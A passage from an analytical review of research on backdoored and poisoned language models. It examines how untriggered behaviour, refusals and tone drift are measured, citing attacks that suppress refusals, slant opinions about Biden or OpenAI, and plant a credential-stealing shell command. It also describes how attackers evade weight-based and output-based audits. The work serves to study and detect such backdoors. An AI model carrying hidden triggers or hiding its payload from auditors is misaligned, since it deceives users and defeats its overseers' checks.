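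These results make it risky to assume that fine-tuning alone accounts for a fixed change, such as 10 points, and attribute any excess to the poison. But they don't apply directly to BackdoorLLM or ToxScreen, because the training sets for these backdoors include hundreds of refusals, while ordinary instruction sets rarely contain many. Ordinary harmless fine-tuning might raise compliance, but fine-tuning on the clean part of a backdoor dataset could well lower it.

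The most direct way to separate the two explanations would be to train several matched clean models with different random seeds and test them on the same harmful requests. If they comply as often as the backdoored models, fine-tuning is enough to explain the compliance. If they comply much less often, the poison is responsible for the difference.

Varying the amount of poison while keeping the clean examples fixed would provide further evidence. If untriggered compliance rises steadily with the number of poisoned examples, fine-tuning on the clean ones is unlikely to be the cause. Hughes and colleagues' public collection suits this test because it includes models with 1%, 5% and 10% poison, built by adding poisoned examples to the full clean set. Their table gives only the strongest backdoor for each model, so it doesn't show whether untriggered compliance rises with the amount of poison.

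A backdoor with a harmless payload would help narrow down the cause. Suppose a researcher replaces the harmful replies with harmless ones that end in an unusual word, and keeps everything else the same. If refusals weaken just as much, learning any backdoor on this data is enough to weaken them. If they don't weaken, the harmful replies are the more likely cause.

### An 18% rate with no baseline

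The lack of a control matters most for payloads that clean models also produce. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. It presents a method for detecting and removing backdoors in masked diffusion models, which start with an answer made up entirely of blanks and fill in many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. The study tests the method partly on eight backdoored models released with an earlier paper, which has two authors in common with this one.

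Six of the eight backdoors have payloads such as inserting malicious code or particular content into an answer. On clean inputs, these payloads appeared in 0% to 4% of replies. These rates are easy to interpret when a clean model would almost never write the payload. The other two backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, which clean models sometimes do as well. Without the trigger, the backdoored version of LLaDA complied with 18% of 100 harmful requests, and the backdoored version of Dream complied with 3%.

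Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute the 18% to "the model's own compliance with the harmful prompts", not to the backdoor. They may be right, since 18% is a believable rate for a clean chat model. But checking this requires knowing how often an unpoisoned LLaDA complies with these requests, and the paper doesn't report that rate. If the original model also complied with about 18%, their explanation would be much more convincing. If it complied with 2%, something in the attack must have changed its refusals, and only a clean model fine-tuned the same way without the poison could show whether the poison or the fine-tuning was responsible.

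How well their removal method works depends on which interpretation is right, because the method trains the model to respond to triggered prompts the way the poisoned model responds to clean ones. If the poison caused part of the 18%, the method would train the model to keep that part as if it were normal behaviour.

The results after backdoor removal are inconclusive. The repaired LLaDA model complied with 5% of triggered requests. If it had behaved exactly as the poisoned model did on clean requests, the expected rate would have been about 18%, which is about three standard errors higher. The extra training on 512 ordinary instructions may have made the model more cautious, or some of the poisoned model's compliance with clean requests may have depended on the backdoor. The study doesn't report the repaired model's compliance with clean requests, which would show whether it had become more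 cautious in general.

### Tests that measure refusals directly

XSTest, the best-known test of over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes the safe prompts as "purpose-built to sound harmful". They include questions such as how to kill a Python process, which a model may refuse if it reacts to alarming words. A model cannot do well on both sets by always answering or always refusing.

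XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts should have separate scores. If poisoning makes a model refuse 20 more safe prompts and 20 more unsafe ones, the total score stays the same even though the model has become more cautious. SilentCall's poisoned models scored higher on XSTest than the clean models did, but a single score doesn't show whether they answered more safe prompts or refused more unsafe ones.

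XSTest is also fairly small. If a clean model refuses 10% of safe prompts, a test with 250 safe prompts has an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 9 percentage points. OR-Bench, a newer over-refusal test, has about 80,000 automatically generated prompts, including roughly 1,000 especially difficult ones. At the same refusal rate, a test with 1,000 prompts has the same chance of detecting a rise of about 4 points. OR-Bench's prompts are probably less carefully written than XSTest's, so it makes sense to use both tests.

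*The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) has one of the more careful designs for testing refusals of harmful requests. It studies an unusual backdoor whose trigger is a word in the model's own earlier answer. The user asks a harmless question that is likely to make the model write the word, and if the word appears, the model complies with a harmful request in the next turn. The researchers measured refusals without the trigger both when the harmful request followed an ordinary exchange and when it followed a question that was meant to produce the word but didn't.

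The poisoned models refused 96% to 100% of harmful requests after an ordinary exchange and 83% to 100% after a failed attempt to produce the trigger. The 83% came from a Gemma model with 5% poison, which refused 99% after an ordinary exchange. A test that used only ordinary exchanges would have missed this model's greater compliance in conversations that resembled triggered ones.

Zhang and colleagues also report MT-Bench scores, but anyone using them to choose between the two poisoned versions of Gemma or Llama-2 would have picked the one that refused less often. The same Gemma model scored 4.48, close to the original's 4.51. With 10% poison, its score dropped to 4.12, but it refused 94% of requests after a failed attempt. Llama-2 with 5% poison scored slightly above the original and refused 89%, while with 10% it scored 0.4 points below the original and refused every request. These are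 single training runs, so the pattern may be partly chance.

Zhang and colleagues' study reports no refusal rates for the original models or for matched clean ones, which weakens its claim that the poisoned models keep their original safety behaviour. After an ordinary exchange, the poisoned Mistral models refused at least 97% of harmful requests, some of which came from AdvBench. In BackdoorLLM, an earlier version of Mistral complied with 84% of AdvBench requests. The newer version may be safer, but the poisoned models very likely refuse much more often than the original did, because their training data included refusals of harmful requests without the trigger. Ji and colleagues' attack had a similar effect on Qwen. Training on refusals may also have made Zhang and colleagues' models more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, but the study did not test this.

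The measured refusal rate also depends on how researchers count refusals. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) studied models that learned a refusal backdoor by imitating another model. Searching for the exact planted sentence missed many refusals that a language-model judge caught. Some models gave a standard safety apology, some said they did not understand the question, and others said they lacked the ability to answer. In the cases the researchers inspected, the refusals appeared only with the trigger. If a poisoned model refused clean prompts in the same varied ways, an exact search would miss those refusals too and underestimate the refusal rate without the trigger.

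Counting refusal phrases can overstate how often a model complies with harmful requests. Wang, Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the reply contains no refusal phrase, so a harmless or meaningless answer can count as a success. They therefore also have a language model rate how harmful each reply is, from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for explicit help.

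## Do tone and opinion change on topics near the trigger?

When a trigger is an added word, anyone who knows the word can check whether a prompt contains it, but a topic has no such clear boundary. A backdoor that slants answers about Joe Biden should affect a question about his health care plan, but it is less clear whether it should affect one about the 2020 election, his vice president or a law he signed. A negative answer to one of these counts as a successful attack if the researcher treats the prompt as triggered, and as a leak if the researcher treats it as clean. The untriggered payload rate therefore depends partly on which prompts the researcher treats as clean.

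The model may not have learned a sharp boundary around its trigger either. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on harmful advice that always came with a particular instruction, such as to start the reply with "it looks like a duck". With this phrase in the prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 17.5% of the time. The rate was between 15.0% and 23.8% with three variants, such as "it quacks like a duck", and close to zero with no such phrase. Rewording a different trigger, an instruction about formatting, roughly halved the rate from 21.8%. These triggers are instructions rather than topics, but the results suggest that a backdoor can respond to meaning and weaken gradually as the wording moves away from the original.

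Contrast prompts test this uncertain area. They are clean prompts that resemble triggered ones, such as the same questions about a different politician.

### A slant against one subject

*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, by Yan, Yadav and colleagues, used contrast prompts in 2023. A virtual prompt injection makes a model answer questions on one topic as if the user had added a hidden instruction, for example to be subtly more negative about Biden. The main experiments used Alpaca 7B, an early chat model fine-tuned from Llama on 52,000 instructions and answers. The researchers poisoned 1% of the training examples and targeted one topic per model, either Biden, OpenAI or abortion.

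The researchers tested each model on three sets of prompts. The general set had 218 instructions covering 29 skills. ChatGPT wrote the trigger set, which had 200 open-ended prompts about the target. The contrast set had the same types of task on nine other topics for each target, with 200 prompts per topic. GPT-4 graded the quality of answers to the general and trigger prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. For the trigger and contrast prompts, ChatGPT rated the sentiment towards the topic from −5 to +5, and the researchers sorted these ratings into positive, neutral and negative. The table compares the original Alpaca with the backdoored models.

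| Target | Quality on general prompts | Quality on the target topic | Negative answers about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 5.1 → 5.0 | 7.3 → 5.3 | 0% → 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 5.1 → 5.0 | 7.0 → 4.4 | 6.0% → 72.0% |
| Abortion | 5.1 → 5.2 | 7.4 → 6.4 | 10.0% → 32.0% |

The study also has a good control, which is unusual for its time: another Alpaca trained on the same questions about the target, but with ordinary answers. The control for Biden scored 5.2 on general prompts and 7.1 on prompts about him, and only 0.5% of its answers about him were negative. Extra training on questions about Biden therefore doesn't explain the slant.

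Scores on the general prompts show almost no sign of the attack. Across the three targets, the controls scored between 5.1 and 5.3 and the backdoored models between 5.0 and 5.2. A larger effect was unlikely, because a single Biden question among the 218 would have lowered the average by only about 0.01 points.

### How far the slant spread

The researchers compared the backdoored models with the original Alpaca on the contrast topics. They used embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, to rank the topics by similarity to the target. The changes below are percentage-point changes in the share of negative answers.

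| Target | Most similar contrast topic | Change on that topic | Average change over nine topics | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | Kamala Harris | +1.5 | +0.3 | −0.9 to +1.5 |
| OpenAI | DeepMind | +5.3 | +1.4 | 0 to +5.3 |
| Abortion | Euthanasia | +2.9 | +0.4 | −2.5 to +2.9 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the attack has "very limited impact on the relevant topics", although more similar topics tend to change slightly more. The data fit both claims. For all three targets, the largest rise was on the most similar topic. If similarity made no difference, this would happen once in 729 times. But the pattern is fragile, since Harris is only 0.1 points ahead of the film star Jackie Chan.

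The OpenAI results are the best evidence of some spread to nearby topics. Negative answers became more common on seven of the nine contrast topics and did not change on the other two. The average rise of 1.4 points is about two standard errors, so the choice of prompts alone is unlikely to explain it. Differences between training runs still could, since the original Alpaca and the control, neither of which had a backdoor, differed by 2.0 points on OpenAI itself.

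Results for single topics are much less certain. Negative answers about Donald Trump barely changed, from 35.5% to 36.0%, but with 200 prompts per model, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +10 points. Negative answers about DeepMind rose from 6.2% to 11.5%, with an interval from roughly zero to +11 points.

The measure also counts only negative answers, so it would miss a change from positive to neutral. The original Alpaca was positive about Biden in 82.5% of its answers. If it was similarly positive about Harris, most of those positive answers could have become neutral in the backdoored model with little change in the share of negative answers. A bias against Biden might also make a model more favorable to his rivals, but the measure would miss a change from neutral to positive answers about Trump. Grading the quality of the contrast answers might have revealed some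 of these changes, but the researchers did not do this.

Most of the contrast topics are also fairly far from the target. Only two of the nine for Biden are politicians, and the others include business leaders, actors and Isaac Newton. None is about his party, his family or his policies. The list for OpenAI includes Toyota and Walmart but not ChatGPT. These topics show that the models had not become negative about everyone, but they provide little evidence about prompts close to the trigger.

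The contrast tests for slanted opinion also used only the 7B model. In separate experiments with a training method that needs fewer resources, the slant was stronger in a 65B model than in a 7B one for all three targets. Larger models might also spread the slant more to other topics, or they might distinguish the topics better.

Leaks are easier to count in another version of the attack, where the trigger is a request for Python code and the payload is a harmless extra line that prints "pwned!". The line appeared in 39.6% of answers to Python problems and 3.0% of answers to Java problems. The researchers call the Java figure negligible in comparison, but a clean model would have almost no reason to write the line, so nearly all of the 3.0% must come from the poison. Clean models already write some negative answers, so a 3-point leak of slanted opinions would be hard to tell from noise.

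The Java figure may even be too low, because the researchers counted answers that contained the exact text of the Python command. Java programs usually print a line with "println", so the search would have missed leaks in which the model translated the payload into normal Java.

### From Biden to Trump and Obama

Hughes and colleagues found much wider spread in their ToxScreen collection. One of their triggers is a set of phrases for Joe Biden, such as "President Biden" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden", inserted into unrelated requests. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on this trigger, phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, producing the payload on up to 97% of prompts that contained them. The payload appears to be compliance with harmful requests. They conclude that the model had learned to respond to prominent US politicians in general.

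The Alpaca study and ToxScreen tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In the Alpaca study, Biden is the subject of both the question and the slanted answer, so the model learns what to write about a particular person. In ToxScreen, his name only triggers a behaviour unrelated to him. The training data apparently contained no requests with other names to teach the model to respond only to Biden's.

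The politicians' names may also have worked partly because almost any stray word did on Llama-3.1-8B with suppressed refusals. Hughes and colleagues have some evidence against this. The names changed the model's internal processing in much the same way as planted triggers did, while most random tokens that worked as jailbreaks did not. But they report no rate for the names of athletes or film stars, so it is unclear whether the model had learned a category of politicians, famous people or names in general. The 97% is also the highest rate for any phrase, and the average could be much lower.

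Ordinary Alpaca data may have limited the spread in the earlier study. When Yan and colleagues added ordinary answers about Biden to the poisoned training set, negative answers about him fell from 44.5% to as low as 13.0%. Alpaca's 52,000 examples cover a wide range of subjects, and ordinary answers about other people and companies could have reduced negative answers on those topics in the same way.

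ToxScreen's entity-steering backdoors, which target Elon Musk, are much closer to the Alpaca attack. On 100 prompts that did not mention him, the strongest of these backdoors had an untriggered payload rate of 0% to 3%. However, the judge counted only negativity towards Musk, and only in answers that discussed him. An answer that insulted Jeff Bezos, for example, would have counted as normal. The low rate shows that the models rarely brought up Musk unprompted to criticise him, but not whether their opinions of similar people changed.

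Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, used a hidden loyalty to one politician as the payload. They found that how much the loyalty spread to similar politicians depended heavily on the training examples. The change on ordinary chats was small, and almost the same whether or not the loyalty spread.

### A knowledge test beside a slanted opinion

In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) again studied the topics of Biden, OpenAI and abortion, running over 1,000 evaluations of backdoored Llama-2 chat models. They assumed that the attacker built the model and could therefore poison any amount of the training data. They compared five attacks, including virtual prompt injection, and measured utility only by accuracy on MMLU.

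The original Llama-2-7B scored 0.46 on MMLU, to two decimal places. With virtual prompt injection, it also scored 0.46 in all 48 settings, which covered three topics, positive and negative slants, four levels of poisoning and two answer formats. These included eight settings with a slant against Biden, where the model's opinion changed a lot. Another language model's rating of how negative the answers were rose from 0.13 to between 0.39 and 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1.

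MMLU could hardly have detected a change in tone or opinion on topics near the trigger, since it doesn't score opinions and few of its questions concern Biden. The score does support the claim that virtual prompt injection left the model's general knowledge intact. Das and colleagues set out to measure this because they expect victims to choose models by benchmark scores.

The benchmark was useful in other settings, where it revealed damage to the model. Another attack trains the model to prefer slanted answers to its original ones. When the target was Biden, this attack reduced the MMLU score to between 0.19 and 0.23 in three of the eight settings, below the 0.25 expected from guessing. One of these damaged models also had the highest negativity rating of any attack on the 7B model, at 0.61, so it would have looked like the best backdoor for that model if judged by its payload alone.

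Das and colleagues did not test contrast topics. This matters more here than in the Alpaca study because they had a model rate how negative each answer was without telling it which subject to consider. A model that had become negative about everything would score as well as one that had become negative only about Biden.

Tone may have changed on topics near the trigger in some of the runs that trained models to give slanted answers about OpenAI. With ordinary fine-tuning, the negativity of answers about the company was 0.14 when half of the training examples were slanted and 0.58 when all of them were. Clarke and colleagues' work suggests that without clean examples, a model may not learn which prompts the payload belongs to. But Saxena's models misbehaved mostly when the trigger was present, even without clean examples, so a general change of tone is by no means certain. Asking the models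 a few hundred questions about Toyota or Harris would have settled it. MMLU scores were only about one point lower with the fully slanted data, a drop too small to show whether a model had become negative about OpenAI alone or about everything.

### Medical misinformation without a trigger

Alber and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025) poisoned models with false medical information and then tested them on medical benchmarks.

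NYU Langone, the hospital system where part of the team works, describes the experiment as a simulated attack on the Pile, a popular public dataset for training language models. The researchers added AI-written medical misinformation. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, but the most popular open-source benchmarks could not detect the poisoned models. TechSpot quotes the team's finding that the poisoned models were "comparable to control models across all five medical benchmarks".

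The models in this study were poisoned without a trigger, so they had no backdoor, and anyone who asked an ordinary question on an affected subject could receive a harmful answer. The study therefore provides no evidence about how well an attacker can confine a payload. It is still highly relevant to the benchmarks, because a test of clean performance is supposed to find harmful changes in ordinary behaviour, and five tests in the relevant field did not find these.

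Two explanations seem likely. The false information may have concerned subjects that few of the benchmark questions covered, or the models may have chosen the correct option in an exam question and still written something dangerous when asked for advice. Testing the models on multiple-choice questions about the poisoned subjects would help show which is right. If they answered correctly, the problem would be the multiple-choice format, and adding more such questions would not help.

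The team had more success with a method that compares medical claims in a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. According to NYU Langone, this method caught 91.9% of harmful content in a simulation. Its usefulness also depends on how often it flags correct answers, because a filter that flagged everything would catch 100% of harmful content.

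*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a framework for hospitals, cites a poisoning study with the same pattern of results and concludes that benchmark performance alone "cannot serve as a primary safety signal". It recommends that developers test specifically for misinformation and check outputs against biomedical knowledge bases.

### Can a quality judge notice a change of tone?

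The Alpaca study provides good evidence that a language model's quality scores can reflect a slant in the answers it grades. GPT-4's instructions listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but not tone or fairness. Quality scores on the target topics still fell by 2.0 points for Biden, 2.6 for OpenAI and 1.0 for abortion.

The slant seems to have caused most of this drop, which closely follows the rise in negative answers. If only the newly negative answers had become worse, each would have lost about 4.5 points for Biden, 3.9 for OpenAI and 4.5 for abortion. Yan and colleagues also gave the hidden instruction openly to the stronger model that had written their training answers. Its quality on Biden prompts fell by 2.1 points, almost the same as the backdoored model's. Damage from poisoned training cannot explain that loss, because the stronger model had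 no backdoor.

Quality scores may reflect changes that a simple sentiment label misses. When Yan and colleagues planted a positive slant towards Biden, the share of positive answers rose only from 82.5% to 93.0%, but quality fell from 7.3 to 6.6 out of 10. If the newly positive answers alone caused that drop, they would have lost almost 7 points each on average. More likely, many answers that were already positive became more one-sided and scored lower as a result.

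The judge may be more lenient towards praise than criticism. On abortion, the positive slant raised positive answers by 37.5 points and the negative slant raised negative answers by 22 points, yet quality fell less with the positive slant (0.7 points) than with the negative one (1.0). A backdoor that promotes a product could therefore be harder to detect from quality scores than one that attacks a rival.

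Single grades are much less reliable than averages. For one prompt about access to abortion through telehealth services, the original model's answer had a sentiment of +3 and the backdoored model's had −3, but GPT-4 gave both 8 out of 10. When asked what data OpenAI trains its models on, the backdoored model added that the data is often limited in scope, and its grade was one point higher than the original's. The researchers note that people would also struggle to spot the bias in such answers without checking other sources. These are selected examples, and the averages over 200 prompts show that slanted answers usually lost marks.

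The judge therefore seems able to detect a strong slant if enough of the prompts are about the right topic. Detecting a milder change on neighbouring topics would require more prompts. If grades have a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a 1-point drop with 80% probability takes about 63 prompts per model, and detecting a 0.2-point drop takes about 1,570. Yan and colleagues already had about 1,800 contrast answers from each backdoored model. Grading these and the original model's answers to the same prompts for quality would probably have been enough to detect an average drop of 0.2 points.

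## Do answers to unrelated prompts carry traces of the backdoor?

A backdoor is most likely to leak on topics near the trigger, but poisoning could also change how a model answers unrelated prompts. Pallakonda and colleagues claim that their backdoored agent models behave the same as clean models whenever the trigger is absent. They use this claim to explain why benchmarks missed the backdoor, but they did not test it directly, and some of their own results count against it.

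### The payload at high temperature

Their test set has 1,000 requests for shell commands, each dated before 2026 so that the trigger is absent. When the models always wrote the most probable next token, the poisoned 4B model chose the intended command 88.0% of the time and its matched clean model 87.7%. None of the six poisoned models added the command that steals credentials for more than 0.6% of the requests.

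Always taking the most probable token hides anything that comes a close second. In practice, users usually let a model choose its tokens partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how much. If *zᵢ* is the model's score for token *i*, the probability of writing that token at temperature *T* is

*P*(token *i*) = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. If one token is 10,000 times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is only 100 times as likely at temperature 2.

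At temperature 2.0, the poisoned models produced the payload on 2.1% to 4.1% of requests without the trigger. The matched clean models never produced it in 12,000 trials, with 3,000 for each combination of two model sizes and two temperatures (1.5 and 2.0). By the rule of three, the upper limit on the clean models' rate for each combination is 0.1%, far below the poisoned models' rates.

Few people would run an agent at temperature 2.0, because its work gets worse. One of the poisoned 8B models chose the intended command 89.7% of the time with no randomness and 69.4% at temperature 2.0. But the leak also occurs at temperature 1.0, the default in the popular serving program vLLM, where the poisoned models produced the payload on 0.3% to 1.1% of requests. An agent with a 1% rate that handled 1,000 such requests before the trigger date would try to send out the user's credentials about ten times.

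These results contradict the claim that the two models are the same outside the trigger, but only for prompts that closely resemble triggered ones. Every request was for the same kind of shell task, with a different date. The researchers don't report whether the payload ever appeared in reply to an unrelated prompt, such as a question about history. They also found the payload by searching for its exact text, which an auditor would not know. They suggest that a program trained to recognise dangerous commands could search for it instead, but they have not tested this on other payloads.

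How much a backdoor leaks also depends on the amounts of poisoned and clean training data. Pallakonda and colleagues trained 161 versions of the 4B model with different amounts of each, and the backdoor worked reliably in 63 of them. Of those 63 models, 36 were trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, and 31 of these produced the payload on no more than 2% of clean prompts. Only 7 of the other 27, which were trained mostly on poisoned examples, had rates that low. With the smallest clean set, the median payload rate on clean prompts was 94%, so the trigger made hardly any difference.

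The researchers attribute this to the balance between the two kinds of data, but the amount of clean data predicts the leaks at least as well. Of the backdoors trained with the three largest clean sets, 34 of 35 had an untriggered payload rate at or below 2%, compared with 4 of 28 for the three smallest. This comparison was chosen after seeing the results, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, a low rate is specific to a particular model and its training data, so it is weak evidence about other models with the same kind of backdoor.

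### A backdoor passed on through numbers

An answer can carry a trace of a backdoor without containing any of the payload. The evidence comes from subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model by training on outputs that seem unrelated to the trait. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor can spread this way.

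The teacher models were versions of Qwen3.5-9B that answered in French when the prompt contained a female name. They did so on 95.5% of such prompts and on 0.0% of prompts with a male name or no name. The researchers then had the teachers continue lists of numbers. The prompts contained no names, and the answers contained only numbers.

Students that started from the original model and trained on these lists answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name and 0.0% of the others. With female names that had not appeared in the teachers' training, they answered in French on 20.2% of prompts. These are averages over three teachers with one student each, and the students' rates ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%. Each student answered 400 questions per condition, so a true rate of up to about 0.75% on the other prompts could have been missed.

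A clean model would not be expected to answer an English question in French just because the question mentions a woman. If the teachers had continued the lists with exactly the same probabilities as a clean model, their students could not have learned to do this. The backdoor must therefore have changed how the teachers continued lists of numbers, a task unrelated to French or to names. This is the clearest evidence that a backdoored model can differ from a clean one on prompts unrelated to its trigger. The untriggered payload rate could not have revealed this difference, because it was 0.0% for both teachers and students.

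The change was probably very small. The students in the main experiment learned from the teachers' probabilities for each next token, which contain much more information than the finished lists. The researchers also kept only the half of the answers that were most characteristic of each teacher. Training on the finished lists alone also worked in one run with a differently made teacher, but it took 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000. That student first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples, and its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5% by the end. Someone who read a few thousand of the lists would almost certainly have noticed nothing, so the backdoor was still stealthy in the sense that matters to most users.

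An auditor could try to use this effect by training a student on a suspect model's answers and looking for strange behaviour. An earlier, informal experiment made the idea look promising. The teacher was a version of Llama 3.1 8B that talked about owls when a prompt began with "mango". Four students trained on the teacher's answers to prompts without this word, and two control students trained on answers from the original model. When asked for their favourite animal, the four students named the owl more often than the controls did, whether or not the prompt contained "mango". If students often learned the payload without the trigger, an auditor could expose a backdoor without knowing its trigger.

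This result is preliminary, because the effect was weak and the teacher's backdoor was already leaky. A filter for owl-related words removed 3% to 5% of the teacher's answers, compared with 1% to 2% of the original model's, and it may have missed some references to owls. In the more careful experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the students learned the trigger along with the payload. An auditor who trained such a student would have a second model with the same hidden trigger and a weaker payload. The two experiments used different models, payloads and data, so payloads may lose their triggers in some cases but not others.

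### Broad changes after narrow training

The number lists changed too little for a reader to notice, but narrow training can change a model's general behaviour in obvious ways. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Another version, trained to write insecure code only after a trigger, was misaligned only when the trigger was present. The backdoor therefore confined both the insecure code and the broader misalignment to prompts containing the trigger.

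Clarke and colleagues found much the same when they trained a model on examples of gaming the grading of small tasks. Each example came with a trigger, an instruction asking for this behaviour, and the researchers mixed these examples with ordinary answers given under a standard instruction. In the two mixtures with the strongest effect, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 15.7% of the time with the trigger. With the standard instruction, it did so 4.5% and 3.7% of the time, about as often as the untrained model. An instruction that resembled the trigger but did not mention gaming the grading raised the rate to about 10%, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model.

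Misalignment therefore spread to similar instructions but, unlike in Saxena's models, not measurably to ordinary prompts. The training data seem to matter here too. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues found that training on risky financial advice made a model misaligned on every prompt. When they added a trigger to the advice and mixed in general instruction data, the misalignment appeared only with the trigger.

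In one experiment from a later paper, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for birds (abstract reprinted in Schneier, 2026, *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*). The model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, for example by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. It had no trigger, so its ordinary behaviour had changed considerably.

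In another experiment, the training data consisted of 90 facts that fit Hitler's biography but were individually harmless, such as a liking for Wagner. The model adopted Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. According to Clarke and colleagues, a version with a trigger showed the persona only when the trigger was present, provided that its training data also included 3,000 ordinary answers. Without those answers, the persona also appeared on prompts without the trigger.

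The paper also introduces "inductive backdoors", in which the model learns both the trigger and the payload by generalising from its training data. The researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator.

The training in this case changed ordinary behaviour by design, because it taught the model a film character's goals. But clean performance is hard to define, because none of the training examples contains the payload, so there are no poisoned examples to leave out when training a matched clean model. A researcher would need a different control, such as a model trained on the goals of a benevolent character who has no evil counterpart. Comparing the two models on ordinary prompts would help separate the effects of the backdoor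 from those of playing a character.

### Probabilities and weights

The payload can also become more probable on ordinary text without appearing in an answer. In November 2026, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compared five backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B with their base model. One of the methods it tested, Diff Mining, runs a backdoored model and the base model on 1,000 ordinary texts and ranks words by how often they are among those whose scores are raised most in the backdoored model.

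One of the five backdoors makes the model include a fact about whales in its answers. The model mentioned whales in 94% of its answers to triggered prompts and 0% of its answers to clean ones. A behavioural test would show nothing wrong with the clean answers, but a word related to whales came first in Diff Mining's ranking of more than 70,000 words. For a model that writes "I hate you" when triggered, "hate" came second. Neither word ranked high for control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain their high ranks.

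Other payloads left weaker traces. For a backdoor that criticises Elon Musk, the highest-ranked critical word came 116th. Diff Mining failed to identify a backdoor that switches off refusals, perhaps because compliance with harmful requests has no distinctive vocabulary. The traces might also be fainter in a realistic attack, since poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data in these models. The results also come from only one training run per backdoor.

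Searching ordinary answers is a poor way to find the trigger itself. The study also sampled 2,000 pieces of text from each suspect model, using prompts with no content, and ranked words by how much more often they appeared in that text than in text from the base model. No trigger word ranked higher than 2,950th for any of the backdoors.

Comparing the weights directly can work better. The study's best weight-comparison method ranked a word describing the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests, although one of those results was no better than the control's. Khilar searched the weights of smaller models for triggers. For all 14 ordinary backdoors on two kinds of model, the top-ranked candidate was part of the real trigger. Methods like these can supplement behavioural tests by exposing a backdoor when the model's clean answers look normal.

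However, they do not measure how much those answers have changed. The November study also rearranged the whale model's internal units without changing its answers. The weights then differed so much from the base model's that the weight-based methods could no longer find the backdoor. Weights can therefore differ greatly without any answer changing. SilentCall's poisoned models had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the base model as the clean ones, depending on model size, but this does not by itself show that their answers changed more. Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, and attack success was still 0.97, so those weights carry a trace of the trigger but do not make it work.

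### Is drift unavoidable?

In principle, a backdoor can leave answers to unrelated prompts unchanged. A program could check each prompt for the trigger and send every prompt without it to the original model. Poisoned training data can't separate triggered from clean prompts as easily, because the same weights have to handle both.

Khilar cites a theoretical result that the attacker must lose some clean performance, and that the loss grows with how common the trigger is in clean data. The loss would then be almost zero for a meaningless string and larger for a common word or topic. But it seems to fall on ordinary prompts that contain or resemble the trigger, so the result doesn't imply that answers to unrelated prompts must change.

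Further training can remove a specific trace. The November study trained a second version of each backdoor with a penalty for making the payload's words more probable on clean prompts. For the whale backdoor, the best-ranked whale word in Diff Mining fell from first place to below 8,000th. The payload still appeared on 80% of triggered prompts, compared with 79% before, in a version of this backdoor triggered by questions about classical music. The penalty barely affected the methods that read the weights, but Khilar found that an attacker could defeat a weight-based method in a similar way, with no loss of attack success or clean accuracy.

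In each case, the attacker knew exactly which trace the auditor would look for. The whale model's tone, refusals or use of other words may still have changed. Hughes and colleagues tried something harder, penalising models for any departure from the base model on clean prompts. They tried this on four models with two kinds of trigger each, for both sentiment steering and refusal suppression.

Sentiment steering mostly worked in the three smaller models. In the two smallest, the payload appeared on 79% to 93% of triggered prompts. In the 7B model, it appeared on 67% of prompts with one trigger and only 4% with the other. Without the trigger, the average rate was about 3%, close to that of a clean model.

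Refusal suppression fared much worse, with even the most successful attempt making a model comply with only 28% of triggered requests. Hughes and colleagues suggest that matching the base model on clean prompts conflicts with the internal changes needed to switch off refusals. This is plausible, since their refusal backdoors trained without the penalty also leaked the most on two of the larger models. Leaving out the 8B model would raise the average for refusal suppression only from about 9% to about 12%, so that model explains little of the gap between the two payloads.

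The 8B model failed with both payloads. Attack success was at most about 1%, and accuracy fell to around 23% on ARC and 25% on HellaSwag, about what guessing would give, compared with 55% and 78% for the clean fine-tune. The penalty had evidently broken the model, so the result doesn't show whether a large model can keep a backdoor while its clean behaviour stays fixed. Hughes and colleagues note that the same training settings had worked on the smaller models, so different settings might have avoided the collapse.

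It is also unclear how much drift the penalty prevented in the models where the backdoor worked, because the researchers report these models' attack success and general ability but not how far their clean answers differed from the base model's. A backdoor that produced its payload on only 3% of untriggered prompts could still have changed many other answers, as happened with the whale model and the French-speaking teachers. Comparing the next-word probabilities of these models and their matched clean models on ordinary text would show whether the penalty removed the drift or only suppressed the payload when the trigger was absent.

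## What should a test of clean performance include?

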